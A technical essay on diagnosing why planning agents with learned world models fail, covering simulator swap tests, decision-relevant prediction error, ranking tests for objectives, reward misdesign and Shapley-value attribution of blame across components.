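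Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.25. The bound on the value error is 49.75 in this example, which equals the actual error, so no smaller bound is possible.

The loss from planning can be twice the error in a single policy's estimated value, or up to 99.5 points out of 100, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it selects. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require the model to misplace no more than about 0.05% of the probability per step, which is hard for a learned model to achieve.

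A large bound does not show that the model caused a failure. If the agent in Lobel and Parr's example has only one available action, no decision changes even though the model gets the value wrong by half. The lemma uses only the largest error anywhere, so the bound is the same whether that error decided the outcome or was in a state the agent never considers. A second version of the lemma in the survey adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data, which fits Pandya's finding about unfamiliar actions.

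### Replacing the model with the real simulator

A swap test directly measures how much the world model's prediction errors harm the agent. The engineer replaces the model's predictions with the real simulator's outcomes for every candidate plan and keeps the encoder, objective and search the same. If success rises, the prediction errors were causing failures.

*Modeling What Changes* (2026) tested a planner on a task in which a robot had to push one of three objects to a goal. With the simulator as its world model, the planner solved every episode in about 11 steps. With either of two learned models it solved none, while random actions solved 15%, so the fault lay in the learned models. The search explored states unlike the training data, and in some of them one model predicted that objects would slide 5 to 10 cm without being touched. New input features and more varied data raised the other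 model's success only to 23%, which is not clearly better than random.

The swap can also leave most failures in place. This happened in *IMWM*, where the search limited performance, and in the test by Alrasheed and colleagues, where a planner that looked five steps ahead often failed to reach distant targets taken from an expert's run. The table gives the results on sixteen Metaworld tasks, three of which were not in the learned model's training data.

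| Distance to the target | Learned model, all tasks | Simulator, all tasks | Simulator, 13 training tasks | Simulator, 3 other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 76% | 92% | 97% | 70% |
| 20 steps | 40% | 41% | 48% | 10% |

The simulator prevented about two thirds of the failures with near targets but almost none with distant ones, where 59% of episodes remained unsolved despite perfect predictions. It also had lower success on the three other tasks (last two columns). Because a simulator needs no training, this means those tasks are harder for this planner. If the learned model also did badly on them, an engineer might wrongly blame gaps in its training data.

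However, this swap changed the objective as well as the predictions. The planner with the learned model compared embeddings, while the one with the simulator compared the real positions of the hand, gripper and objects. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, success fell from 16.9% of episodes with the learned model to 3.8% with the simulator. Perfect predictions are unlikely to cause such a drop, so the change in objective probably did. A cleaner test turns each simulated outcome into an image and passes it through the agent's own encoder, as *IMWM* did.

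When the planner looked further ahead, predicting all twenty steps with the same number of candidates, success on the remaining eight tasks rose to 36.9% with the learned model and 55.0% with the simulator. The gap suggests that prediction errors now mattered more, although the difference in scores may explain part of it.

An engineer can also replace the world model's predictions with the simulator's in only one part of the planner. Pandya's planner uses the world model to help a learned policy propose a plan and to predict the outcomes of variations on that plan. Using the simulator only to predict those outcomes raised the share of the target covered by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 training runs. Using it only to help propose the plan made no detectable difference. The harmful errors were therefore in the predictions that the planner used to compare plans.

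Even with the simulator used for both jobs, coverage depended on where each search started. It was 89.9% when the search started from the policy's new proposal and 49.4% when it started from the previous plan.

### Measuring error on what the decision depends on

An engineer who knows which parts of the state matter can measure the prediction error on those parts alone. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tried this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

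To give each number $j$ a weight, they changed it alone and computed how much the best achievable value $V^*$ changed on average:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\,\big|V^*(s \text{ with } j \text{ changed}) - V^*(s)\big| .$$

They scaled the weights to add up to 1. The decision-relevant prediction error over $H$ steps is then the weighted squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2 .$$

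With equal weights for all twelve numbers, the same formula gives the total error.

They next built artificial world models by adding noise to the true dynamics. This let them move the error between relevant and irrelevant numbers while keeping the total almost the same.

| Where the noise is | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
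| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

The first model has some error even without noise because one of the distractions is random. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

The planner in this experiment reads only the relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not have affected it. The experiment is informative because it shows how badly the total error misleads. Small errors in the relevant numbers were also harmless, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Success stayed at 97% with noise of a tenth of a cell per step and fell to 85% with noise of a fifth of a cell.

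Which prediction errors matter depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a trap. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first task and 82% in the second.

A serious weakness of this measure is that an average can hide errors on rare events. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. The network's average error on the "carrying" number was only 0.07. But at the moment of pick-up it predicted a value of 0.19, and the door opens only above 0.5. Every plan that led through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

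*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar fault in a robot arm's world model, which predicted that a cube would stick to the gripper after a grasp that missed it. Retraining the world model on the robot's failures, and then the planner on the new model, raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%. An engineer should therefore measure errors separately at decisive events such as grasps and contacts.

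Among seven networks trained on recorded moves, decision-relevant error did not predict success. The network with the lowest such error, 0.011, reached the goal in 4% of episodes. Its training had ignored the irrelevant numbers, and its predictions became inaccurate once it had to use its own output as input.

The weights are also hard to obtain. When Wang and colleagues estimated them from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers. Listing the relevant numbers worked as well as using exact weights, but wrongly including the colour in that list weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45.

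### Whether the model keeps actions apart

A planner can choose well only if different actions lead to different predictions. If pushing left and pushing right produce nearly the same embedding, they also get nearly the same predicted cost. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training a small network to infer the action from the embeddings before and after a step. The paper calls a model's steps action-identifiable if the network's error is low.

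One network learns from real steps, where the encoder computes the next embedding from the actual next image, and another learns from predicted steps, where the predictor supplies that embedding. Testing each network on both kinds of step gives four errors.

| Trained on | Error on real steps shows | Error on predicted steps shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real steps | how clearly real embeddings reflect the action | whether predictions reflect it in the same way |
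| Predicted steps | whether the pattern in the predictions holds in reality | how clearly predictions reflect the action |

The second row is needed because the predictor receives the action as an input and can pass it on to its output in a form unrelated to the action's real effect. When it does, the network recovers actions easily from predictions but fails on real steps.

On OGBench-Cube, the error in the top left cell had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for ordinary prediction error, with all measures oriented so that higher is better. Chen and colleagues also changed the training to see whether planning success would change with the error. Adding a term that made actions easier to recover from real steps cut the top left error from 0.37 to 0.16 and raised success from 74% to 84%. A similar term for predicted steps cut the bottom right error from 0.37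 to 0.11, but lowered the top left error only to 0.34 and raised success only to 78%. On two simpler tasks, the two changes worked about equally well.

The top left error does not involve the predictor, so a high value points to the encoder. These errors are comparable only between models for the same task. On Two-Room, the error was 0.80 although the planner succeeded 87% of the time. When actions have the same effect, such as two ways of pushing against a wall, even a perfect model would not reveal which one the agent took.

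### A wrong present state or a wrong prediction of change

The world model includes the agent's estimate of the present state, so a prediction can be wrong because that estimate is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot predicts 8 minutes for a route that takes 20. It may have mistaken the south entrance for the north one, from which the route does take 8 minutes, or it may have the right position but a wrong map. An engineer can test this by entering the true position and repeating the prediction. If the prediction changes to 20 minutes, the position estimate was wrong, and if it stays at 8, the map is wrong.

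The state in a learned world model is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the engineer needs another network to interpret it. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) used this approach in the CARLA driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. Their agent updates its state with every camera image, but when it plans, it has to predict future states without new images. They trained a small network to detect from the updated states whether an obstacle was ahead, then applied the same network to the predicted states. They used 100 scenes with an obstacle and 100 without.

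| Steps predicted | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for detecting the obstacle | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The state estimate contained the obstacle, but the prediction gradually lost it. The planner had a warning signal, the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next state. This signal distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.52), so it did not reveal that the obstacle was missing from the prediction.

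Another possible explanation for the decline is that the detector was trained on state estimates and does worse on predicted states because they differ from its training data. Kwon and colleagues reply that a constant mismatch would cause a single drop instead of a steady decline, but the mismatch could also grow as the prediction gets longer. Training a new detector on predicted states would settle the question, because a score of 0.85 would show that those states still contain the information. The study also covers only one trained model.

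The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the software gave it their coordinates and none when it did not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the lost information, because withholding the coordinates also removed several steering aids and the objective's obstacle penalty. The remaining objective was also wrong, since it rated observed scenes with obstacles above clear ones. The car still avoided none after the researchers corrected that ranking for observed scenes. This is better evidence that the predictions were at fault, although the search might also have missed a way around.

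### When no simulator exists

The three comparisons don't require a simulator if the executed plan and the reference plan have both been run in the real world. Comparing the predictions with the records step by step then shows when the predictions diverged from what happened. A simulator is important for finding out what all the other candidate plans would have done.

Recorded data can partly replace it. The action test by Chen and colleagues needs only recorded steps and takes 3 to 5 seconds per model. On OGBench-Cube, a score based on it picked the better of two models in 83% of pairs, and in 99% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points. But they tuned the score on models for the same task. Without retuning, it picked the better model in 69% of pairs that included a different type of model.

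Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether their models ranked recorded actions above random ones, using 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm. The models did so reliably only for targets at most five recorded frames ahead. The recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded or what the random actions would have led to, so the test can reveal a poor ranking but can't prove that a good one is correct. In simulation, the same kind of test correctly predicted whether the planner would do well or badly on seven of eight new tasks.

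Epidemic policies can be too consequential to test by trying them out. *Graph World Models for Constrained Epidemic Policy Planning* (Su, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that chooses restrictions and allocates vaccines across regions. The historical records contain only the outcomes of policies governments adopted. Governments also tend to tighten restrictions when an outbreak gets worse, so a model trained on these records can get the effect of restrictions wrong and still forecast well.

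Su and colleagues compare policies in two indirect ways. The first uses the model's own forecasts from past data, so it cannot reveal the model's errors. The second starts a simulator from real conditions and runs every policy in it, which gives known outcomes, but only for the simulated epidemic.

A fully synthetic version of the experiment also swapped the simulator's true dynamics into the planner. The planner did worse on average with the learned model in all nine settings, and in one its average shortfall against the best constant policy was 217, compared with 103 with the true dynamics. But the results varied so much between runs that none of the differences was statistically clear, so even a complete swap test needs enough runs to be conclusive.

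Engineers without a simulator or known dynamics often rely on replanning to correct bad predictions, as in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026). They should still store each prediction with the observation that followed, to help diagnose failures later.

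## Testing the objective: does it rank real outcomes correctly?

An agent can predict outcomes accurately and still choose badly if its objective ranks them incorrectly. To test the objective alone, an investigator uses it to score real outcomes, some good and some bad, and checks whether the better ones get lower costs. This test doesn't use the world model's predictions or the search.

The three comparisons include a small version of this test, with only two outcomes. Two can be too few. On Metaworld, for example, the reference plan was bound to score better because its last frame was the goal image.

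### The ranking test

1. Collect real outcomes for the same starting situation and goal, including near misses and bad failures.
2. Rank them by what people want, without using the agent's objective.
3. Compute the agent's objective for each outcome. If the objective compares embeddings, encode the real final image.
4. Count the pairs of outcomes that the objective puts in the right order.

The delivery robot's objective ranks its four routes by minutes: lawn (6), back door (9), corridor (12), ramp (20). The intended cost ranks them back door (9), corridor (12), lawn (16), ramp (20). The objective orders four of the six pairs correctly, but it wrongly puts the lawn ahead of the back door and the corridor.

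Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such counts into a number between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $Q$ the number in the wrong order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the objective ties, and $Y_0$ the number that only the person ties. The robot's objective scores (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both mistakes involve the lawn, which suggests what the objective leaves out, so they are more informative than the total. Without the lawn among the outcomes, the objective would have scored a perfect 1.

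Zhang and Li ran a similar test on the final candidates of a small search. They scored each candidate by its predicted outcome and then by its real one, and measured how good the top-scored candidate was (0 is the best available, 1 is a random pick). These are the results for JEPA-WM:

| Task | Scored on predictions | Scored on real outcomes | Real outcomes, wrong goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
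| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

On PointMaze, choices made using the objective were almost perfect once it scored real outcomes, so the predictions were at fault. On Push-T, the choices were still poor with real outcomes. The last column shows a check that used another episode's goal. As expected, the choices were then no better than chance.

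The Push-T result seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues' finding that the objective usually scored a known solution better there, but this may be because the two tests compared different outcomes. Zhang and Li's candidates had already been selected over several rounds using the same objective, so they were much alike. An objective can score a finished solution above other outcomes and still rank near misses badly. A test should therefore include both easy and hard pairs.

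Showing that an embedding contains the right information is not enough. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, simple linear formulas recovered the state and the actions about equally well from four world models, yet success on Push-T ranged from 49% to 93%. The paper's analysis explains how this can happen. Suppose an outcome's real distance from the goal is $d$, and the encoder turns it into a latent distance between $\mu d$ and $Ld$. Even with perfect predictions, the planner is certain to rank outcome $i$ ahead of outcome $j$ only if

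$$L\,d_i < \mu\,d_j .$$

If $L$ is three times $\mu$, the objective always ranks a block 2 cm from its goal above one more than 6 cm away, but may rank it below one 5 cm away. The paper's ranking tests use predicted outcomes, so either the world model or the objective can cause a low score.

An objective can fail the ranking test because its designers specified the wrong goal or because a learned score is inaccurate. Even an objective that ranks final outcomes correctly can lead to bad plans if the planner evaluates it at the wrong time.

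### Objectives that designers wrote wrongly

A written objective can misrank outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine published reward functions whose totals they could calculate, seven gave the crash a higher total. This check takes only arithmetic, so it can be done without training or running an agent.

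The two functions that passed had problems with risk. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, as in an example by Muslimani and colleagues. The order is right, but a car that crashes on 10% of its trips still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The break-even share of completed trips, $p$, satisfies

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

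This function would allow one crash for every five completed trips. Using the same method, Knox and colleagues found that even the strictest of the nine functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. There is also a practical argument for a mild crash penalty, since a heavy one can teach a beginner agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

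In 13 of the 19 publications in the review, the designers rewarded a style of driving instead of a result, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

Feedback from the ranking test may help designers avoid such mistakes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to adjust the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the adjusted reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five.

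### A distance that stops growing

Latent distance is a simple formula applied to a learned embedding, and it can fail even when the embedding is good. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh tests this on Two-Room, where the planner reached most nearby goals but few distant ones. Singh encoded images of recorded positions and compared the latent distance between each pair of positions with the real distance.

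| Real distance (arena units) | 0–20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | 100–120 | 120–150 | 150–300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean latent distance | 15.9 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 |

Latent distance stops rising about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly past about 120. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance, and moving away can reduce the latent distance it minimizes. In 26 of the 37 failures with distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began, which fits this pattern.

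The predictor did not cause the failure. Its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. The embedding also contained the agent's position, which a linear formula recovered to within 1.7 units on average.

Singh then changed only the objective. One replacement decodes both positions from the embeddings and measures the straight-line distance between them. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps apart two images are. It learned from pairs of frames in the same recording, without information about position. Each result comes from 50 episodes.

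| Objective | Singh's model, 25 steps | Singh's model, 100 steps | Original authors' model, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's model, the learned cost worked best because it accounted for the wall between the rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the distance between decoded positions did not account for the wall. The learned cost correlated less closely with straight-line distance than the decoded distance did (0.82 against 0.99), so someone who had used straight-line distance as the intended ranking would have picked the worse objective.

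### Why the learned cost did worse on another model

With the weights originally released for LeWorldModel, planning with the learned cost reached only 34% of distant goals, against 70% with the decoded positions. Singh traces this to the difference between real and predicted embeddings. The cost network was trained on embeddings of real images, but during planning it has to score predicted ones. Its error was only 3% larger on predicted embeddings than on real ones with Singh's model, but 74% larger with the original model, whose one-step predictions were less accurate. A network can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data, while a linear formula tends to degrade more gradually.

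Singh retrained the network on predicted embeddings as well, which cut the gap from 74% to 11%. The 34% success rate comes from this improved version, so the explanation is incomplete. Singh measured the gap only on recorded actions, so the cost may be less accurate for the actions the search proposes.

If the learned cost function ranks real outcomes well and misranks only predicted ones, the remaining failures count as world-model errors, even though switching to a simpler objective prevented many of them.

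The study covers one simple environment and four models, each from a single training run. The better a model's latent distance ranked real distances, the more often it reached distant goals, but the models also differed in several training settings, so the cause is uncertain. The reported figures do not support Singh's claim that success fell as prediction accuracy rose, since the original paper's model had both a larger prediction error and a lower success rate than Singh's.

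### Learned reachability costs

A reachability cost estimates how many steps separate two states. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the same kind of data and raised success on distant Two-Room goals from 7% to 97%. Shuffling the training labels reduced success to 0%, so the gain did not come just from adding a network.

They also found that plain latent distance did so badly because unrelated differences outweighed differences in position. The directions in the embedding that encode position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance between predicted outcomes and the goal. In a related test, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes when it used only those directions and in 2% when it used all the others.

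The quality of a learned cost depends on its training data. A version trained only on frames up to 50 steps apart solved 37% of episodes, against 98% for one trained on whole recordings. When the training recordings rarely showed the doorway, success was 0%, and adding doorway examples raised it to 100%. The cost also failed when the wall was turned to a new orientation. Learned value functions, which estimate future reward, can have similar gaps.

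A better ranking does not always lead to better planning. On Push-T, Li and colleagues trained a cost function on the true state of the task. Adding it to latent distance improved the ranking of candidates considerably, but success on goals 50 steps away rose only from 40% to 53%. Zhang and Li trained two new scorers that ranked a fixed set of candidates better, and neither raised success. Planning may still fail because the search doesn't propose a good plan, or because it finds new outcomes that the improved score misjudges.

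### Two costs with perfect predictions

When a new objective improves planning with a learned world model, it might help only because it is less sensitive to prediction errors. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) removes this confound by running every candidate in the simulator, encoding the real final image, and comparing two costs on those encodings, which contain no prediction error.

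One objective is the usual latent distance. The other treats the embeddings as points on a curved surface, like a rolled-up sheet of paper, where two points can be close through the air but far apart along the paper. To measure distance along the surface, the method encodes 5,000 training images and links two images when each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The objective is then the length of the shortest route through these links. Each row of the table shows success over 100 episodes.

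| Task and steps to goal | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, perfect predictions | Graph cost, learned predictor | Graph cost, perfect predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-Room, 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-Room, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 25 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| Push-T, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
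| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

With perfect predictions, the graph cost outperformed latent distance by 16 to 81 percentage points in eight of the nine settings tested. In the ninth, Push-T with nearby goals, both objectives did well. The advantage therefore came from the objective. In tests with the learned predictor, using four times as many candidates improved results with latent distance by at most 3.2 points.

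On Two-Room, planning with latent distance did slightly worse with perfect predictions than with learned ones. With perfect predictions and nearby goals, the agent failed 16 times, including 11 cases in which it had reached the goal using the learned predictor. In all 11, it stopped beside the doorway, where latent distance rises before it falls on the way to the goal. You et al. suggest that the learned predictor had underestimated the latent distance after a move forward, and that this error had offset the fault in the objective.

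These stalls also show why the ranking test needs intermediate outcomes. The three comparisons would classify the stalls as search errors, but scoring real positions along the route reveals the rise in cost that stopped the agent.

The graph cost can be wrong too. When You and colleagues halved the number of images, one link in the graph passed through the wall, and success on distant Two-Room goals fell from 96% to 73%. The change also made the rest of the graph sparser, so that link may not explain the whole drop. The graph cost also doesn't solve tasks that depend on contact. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but can't lift it.

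### Scoring a step the agent never carries out

A planner that looks five steps ahead often carries out only the first two before planning again. If it scores each plan by the predicted state after step five, the score depends on a state the agent may never reach.

Suppose plan A brings a robot to its goal at step two and past it by step five. Plan B moves away from the goal for two steps, then reaches it at step five. A planner that scores only the final state picks B. It carries out B's first two steps, which lead away from the goal, and may then pick another plan of the same kind. The agent can therefore keep putting off the steps that reach the goal, even though the objective ranks the two final states correctly.

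Vesessook and Yang's 2026 workshop paper, *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied this problem in planners like LeWorldModel's. Scoring the last step the agent would actually carry out repaired planning on Push-T and Two-Room. Summing the cost over all steps helped substantially on a broader set of tasks. An engineer who judged the world model by the original success rates could have blamed it for a fault in how the planner used the score.

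When a wall blocks the direct route, the agent has to move away from the goal first, and scoring an earlier step penalises this correct move. On a version of Two-Room with a distant door, the planner succeeded 26.5% of the time with the best single-number cost that Vesessook and Yang tried. Giving it intermediate waypoints raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

An investigator can check for this fault by scoring each plan's real outcome both at the end of the full plan and at the point where the agent replans. If the two scores rank the plans differently, the agent's success may depend on which score it uses.

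### Who supplies the intended ranking?

The ranking test compares the objective with what people want, so someone has to specify what that is. In simulated tasks, the environment's designers usually define it with a success test. In the spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues, one author acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues say the people with a stake include passengers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents, and suggest starting with comparisons on which people agree.

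A language model can also rank outcomes from a written description of the task, as in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026). This saves human labour, but if the model misreads the description, the test compares the objective with the wrong standard, so people should check a sample of the model's rankings first.

Sometimes there is no single intended ranking. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that human raters can disagree because of ambiguity or different values, as well as mistakes. In ratings of language-model answers, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) often found separate clusters of opinion instead of small variations around an average. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided comparisons between such answers into uncontroversial and potentially controversial ones. One of its labelling methods matched the original human choice in 93% of the uncontroversial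 cases and 84% of the potentially controversial ones.

Averaging people's penalties can hide such a split. Suppose ten people share the delivery robot's site. Six care only about speed, so they prefer the lawn, which takes 6 minutes, to the back door, which takes 9. The other four would add a penalty of 10 for crossing the lawn. The average penalty is 4, which raises the lawn's total to 10, above the back door's 9. The robot therefore uses the back door, although most people preferred the lawn and nobody proposed a penalty of 4.

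It is better to record each person's ranking separately and to repeat some comparisons later. If people change their own answers, the ranking is noisy. If each person gives the same answer again and those answers conflict, they disagree about what the robot should do.

All ten people agree on four of the six pairs of routes, and the robot's objective ranks all four correctly. They disagree only about whether the lawn is better than the back door and the corridor. Until someone with the authority to decide does so, crossing the lawn does not count as an error in the objective. It becomes one if the site manager bans crossing the lawn and the objective still ranks that route first.

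## Dividing the blame when several parts are wrong

When several parts are faulty, swap tests of one part at a time can mislead.

### All eight combinations of repairs

The delivery robot started with a wrong map, a narrow search and an objective that ignores the lawn. The table shows the result of every combination of repairs.

| Parts repaired | Route taken | Intended cost | Reduction from 20 |
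| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ramp | 20 | 0 |
| World model | Corridor | 12 | 8 |
| Objective | Ramp | 20 | 0 |
| Search | Lawn | 16 | 4 |
| World model and objective | Corridor | 12 | 8 |
| World model and search | Lawn | 16 | 4 |
| Objective and search | Ramp | 20 | 0 |
| All three | Back door | 9 | 11 |

Engineers who try each repair alone on the original robot gain 8 from the world model, 4 from the search and nothing from the objective, so they might miss the fault in the objective. If they start from the fully repaired robot and put back one fault at a time, they lose 11 from the wrong map, 7 from the old objective and 3 from the narrow search. The separate gains add up to 12 and the separate losses to 21, but all three faults together cause a loss of only 11.

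Repairing the objective can even make the result worse. Once the search covers all four routes, the robot crosses the lawn, at a cost of 16. Adding a penalty for the lawn then makes the robot return to the ramp, at a cost of 20, because the map still shows the ramp as the fastest remaining route.

### Three gaps that depend on the order

Engineers who repair the parts one after another can write the loss of 11 as a sum of three gaps, one for each repair. In the order world model, objective, search, the sum is

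$$20-9=(20-12)+(12-12)+(12-9)=8+0+3 .$$

In the order search, objective, world model, it is

$$20-9=(20-16)+(16-20)+(20-9)=4-4+11 .$$

Both sums are correct, but they give the world model 8 or 11 of the loss and the objective 0 or −4.

Ng's lecture slides illustrate how to find the weak point of a face-recognition system, using invented figures. The engineer works from front to back, replacing the output of one component after another with the correct answer, and accuracy rises in steps from 85% to 100%. The largest gain, 5.9 percentage points, comes from face detection. This order makes sense because data flow in one direction, and correcting the last component first would give 100% whatever the earlier ones did. A planning agent has no such natural order because its search uses the world model and the objective for every candidate.

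### Repairs that work only together

Some real planners improve only after two repairs. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested JEPA-WM's planner on six Metaworld tasks in which a robot arm must move an object. When they replaced the learned predictor with the exact simulator but kept the original image-distance cost, the planner solved none of 72 episodes. They then used states the planner had visited to train a new cost that scores the hand's distance to the object before contact and the object's distance to its goal afterwards. With this cost and the simulator, the planner solved 68% of episodes, but with the new cost and the learned predictor, success fell back to near zero.

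Both the cost function and the predictor were at fault. In the original cost function, moving only the hand by 5 cm counted 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target, so the planner favoured a good arm position over a finished task. The predictor did not resolve the fine details of contact. Either repair alone would have brought almost no benefit, so an engineer who tried them one at a time might have abandoned both.

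*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests a modular investment system, gives a useful rule for such cases. If repairing a part recovers performance, that part was a bottleneck, but if it recovers nothing, the part is left "unresolved", because a later component that ignores its input can hide the improvement. In *IMWM*, replacing the learned predictor with the true dynamics did not help on Two-Room. By this rule, that result does not rule out the predictor as a cause of failure, since it might still limit success once the search improves.

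Faults can also be nearly independent on average. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a program that captions photographs. A detector lists the words that fit the image, a language model writes 500 candidate captions from those words, and a reranker picks one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version.

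| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The individual gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The designers had expected the detector to matter most, so they changed their priorities after the test. The full set of corrections to 1,000 images cost $1,850.

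However, a correction sometimes made the caption for an individual image worse. In one case, workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model gave a low probability to a bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide the proceeds of joint work that does not depend on any one order. Applied to repairs, it averages the gain from each repair over every possible order. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the reduction in intended cost from repairing the parts in $S$. The share of part $i$ is

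$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the gain from repairing part $i$ after the parts in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those parts come first. With three parts there are six orders:

| Order of repair | World model | Objective | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model, objective, search | 8 | 0 | 3 |
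| World model, search, objective | 8 | 7 | −4 |
| Objective, world model, search | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Objective, search, world model | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, world model, objective | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Search, objective, world model | 11 | −4 | 4 |
| Average | 7⅔ | 1⅔ | 1⅔ |

The shares always add up to the total, here 11. A part whose repair never changes anything gets zero, and two parts whose repairs always have the same effect get equal shares. When two sets of gains are added together, each part's share is the sum of its shares from the two sets. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

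The world model's share is about 70% of the loss, but this is neither the probability that the world model caused the failure nor the fraction of the loss that repairing it would recover. Repairing it recovers 0, 8 or 11, depending on the order of repairs, and never 7⅔. The objective and the search get equal shares, even though repairing the search first gains 4 and repairing the objective first gains nothing. Engineers deciding what to repair next should therefore look at the grid, starting from the robot's present state.

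### What the shares leave out

The shares depend on how one measures the outcome. Only the fully repaired robot meets the staff's limit of 10 on the intended cost. If $v$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, whichever repair comes last gets all the credit, so each part's share is one third.

The shares of blame also depend on what counts as a repair. Suppose the engineers repair the search by adding only the back door to its list. The robot then never considers the lawn, so its objective no longer matters, and the shares become 9½ for the world model, 0 for the objective and 1½ for the search. The objective's share differs between the two versions of the search, even though its fault is the same in both and both can find the best route.

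In teams of language-model agents, *Agents that Matter* (2026) found large differences between the effect of removing an agent and the effect of improving it. On a programming benchmark, removing the agent that wrote the code lowered success by 0.62 in one team structure and 0.64 in another. Improving the same agent's instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. A part can therefore be essential to the system without being the best one to improve.

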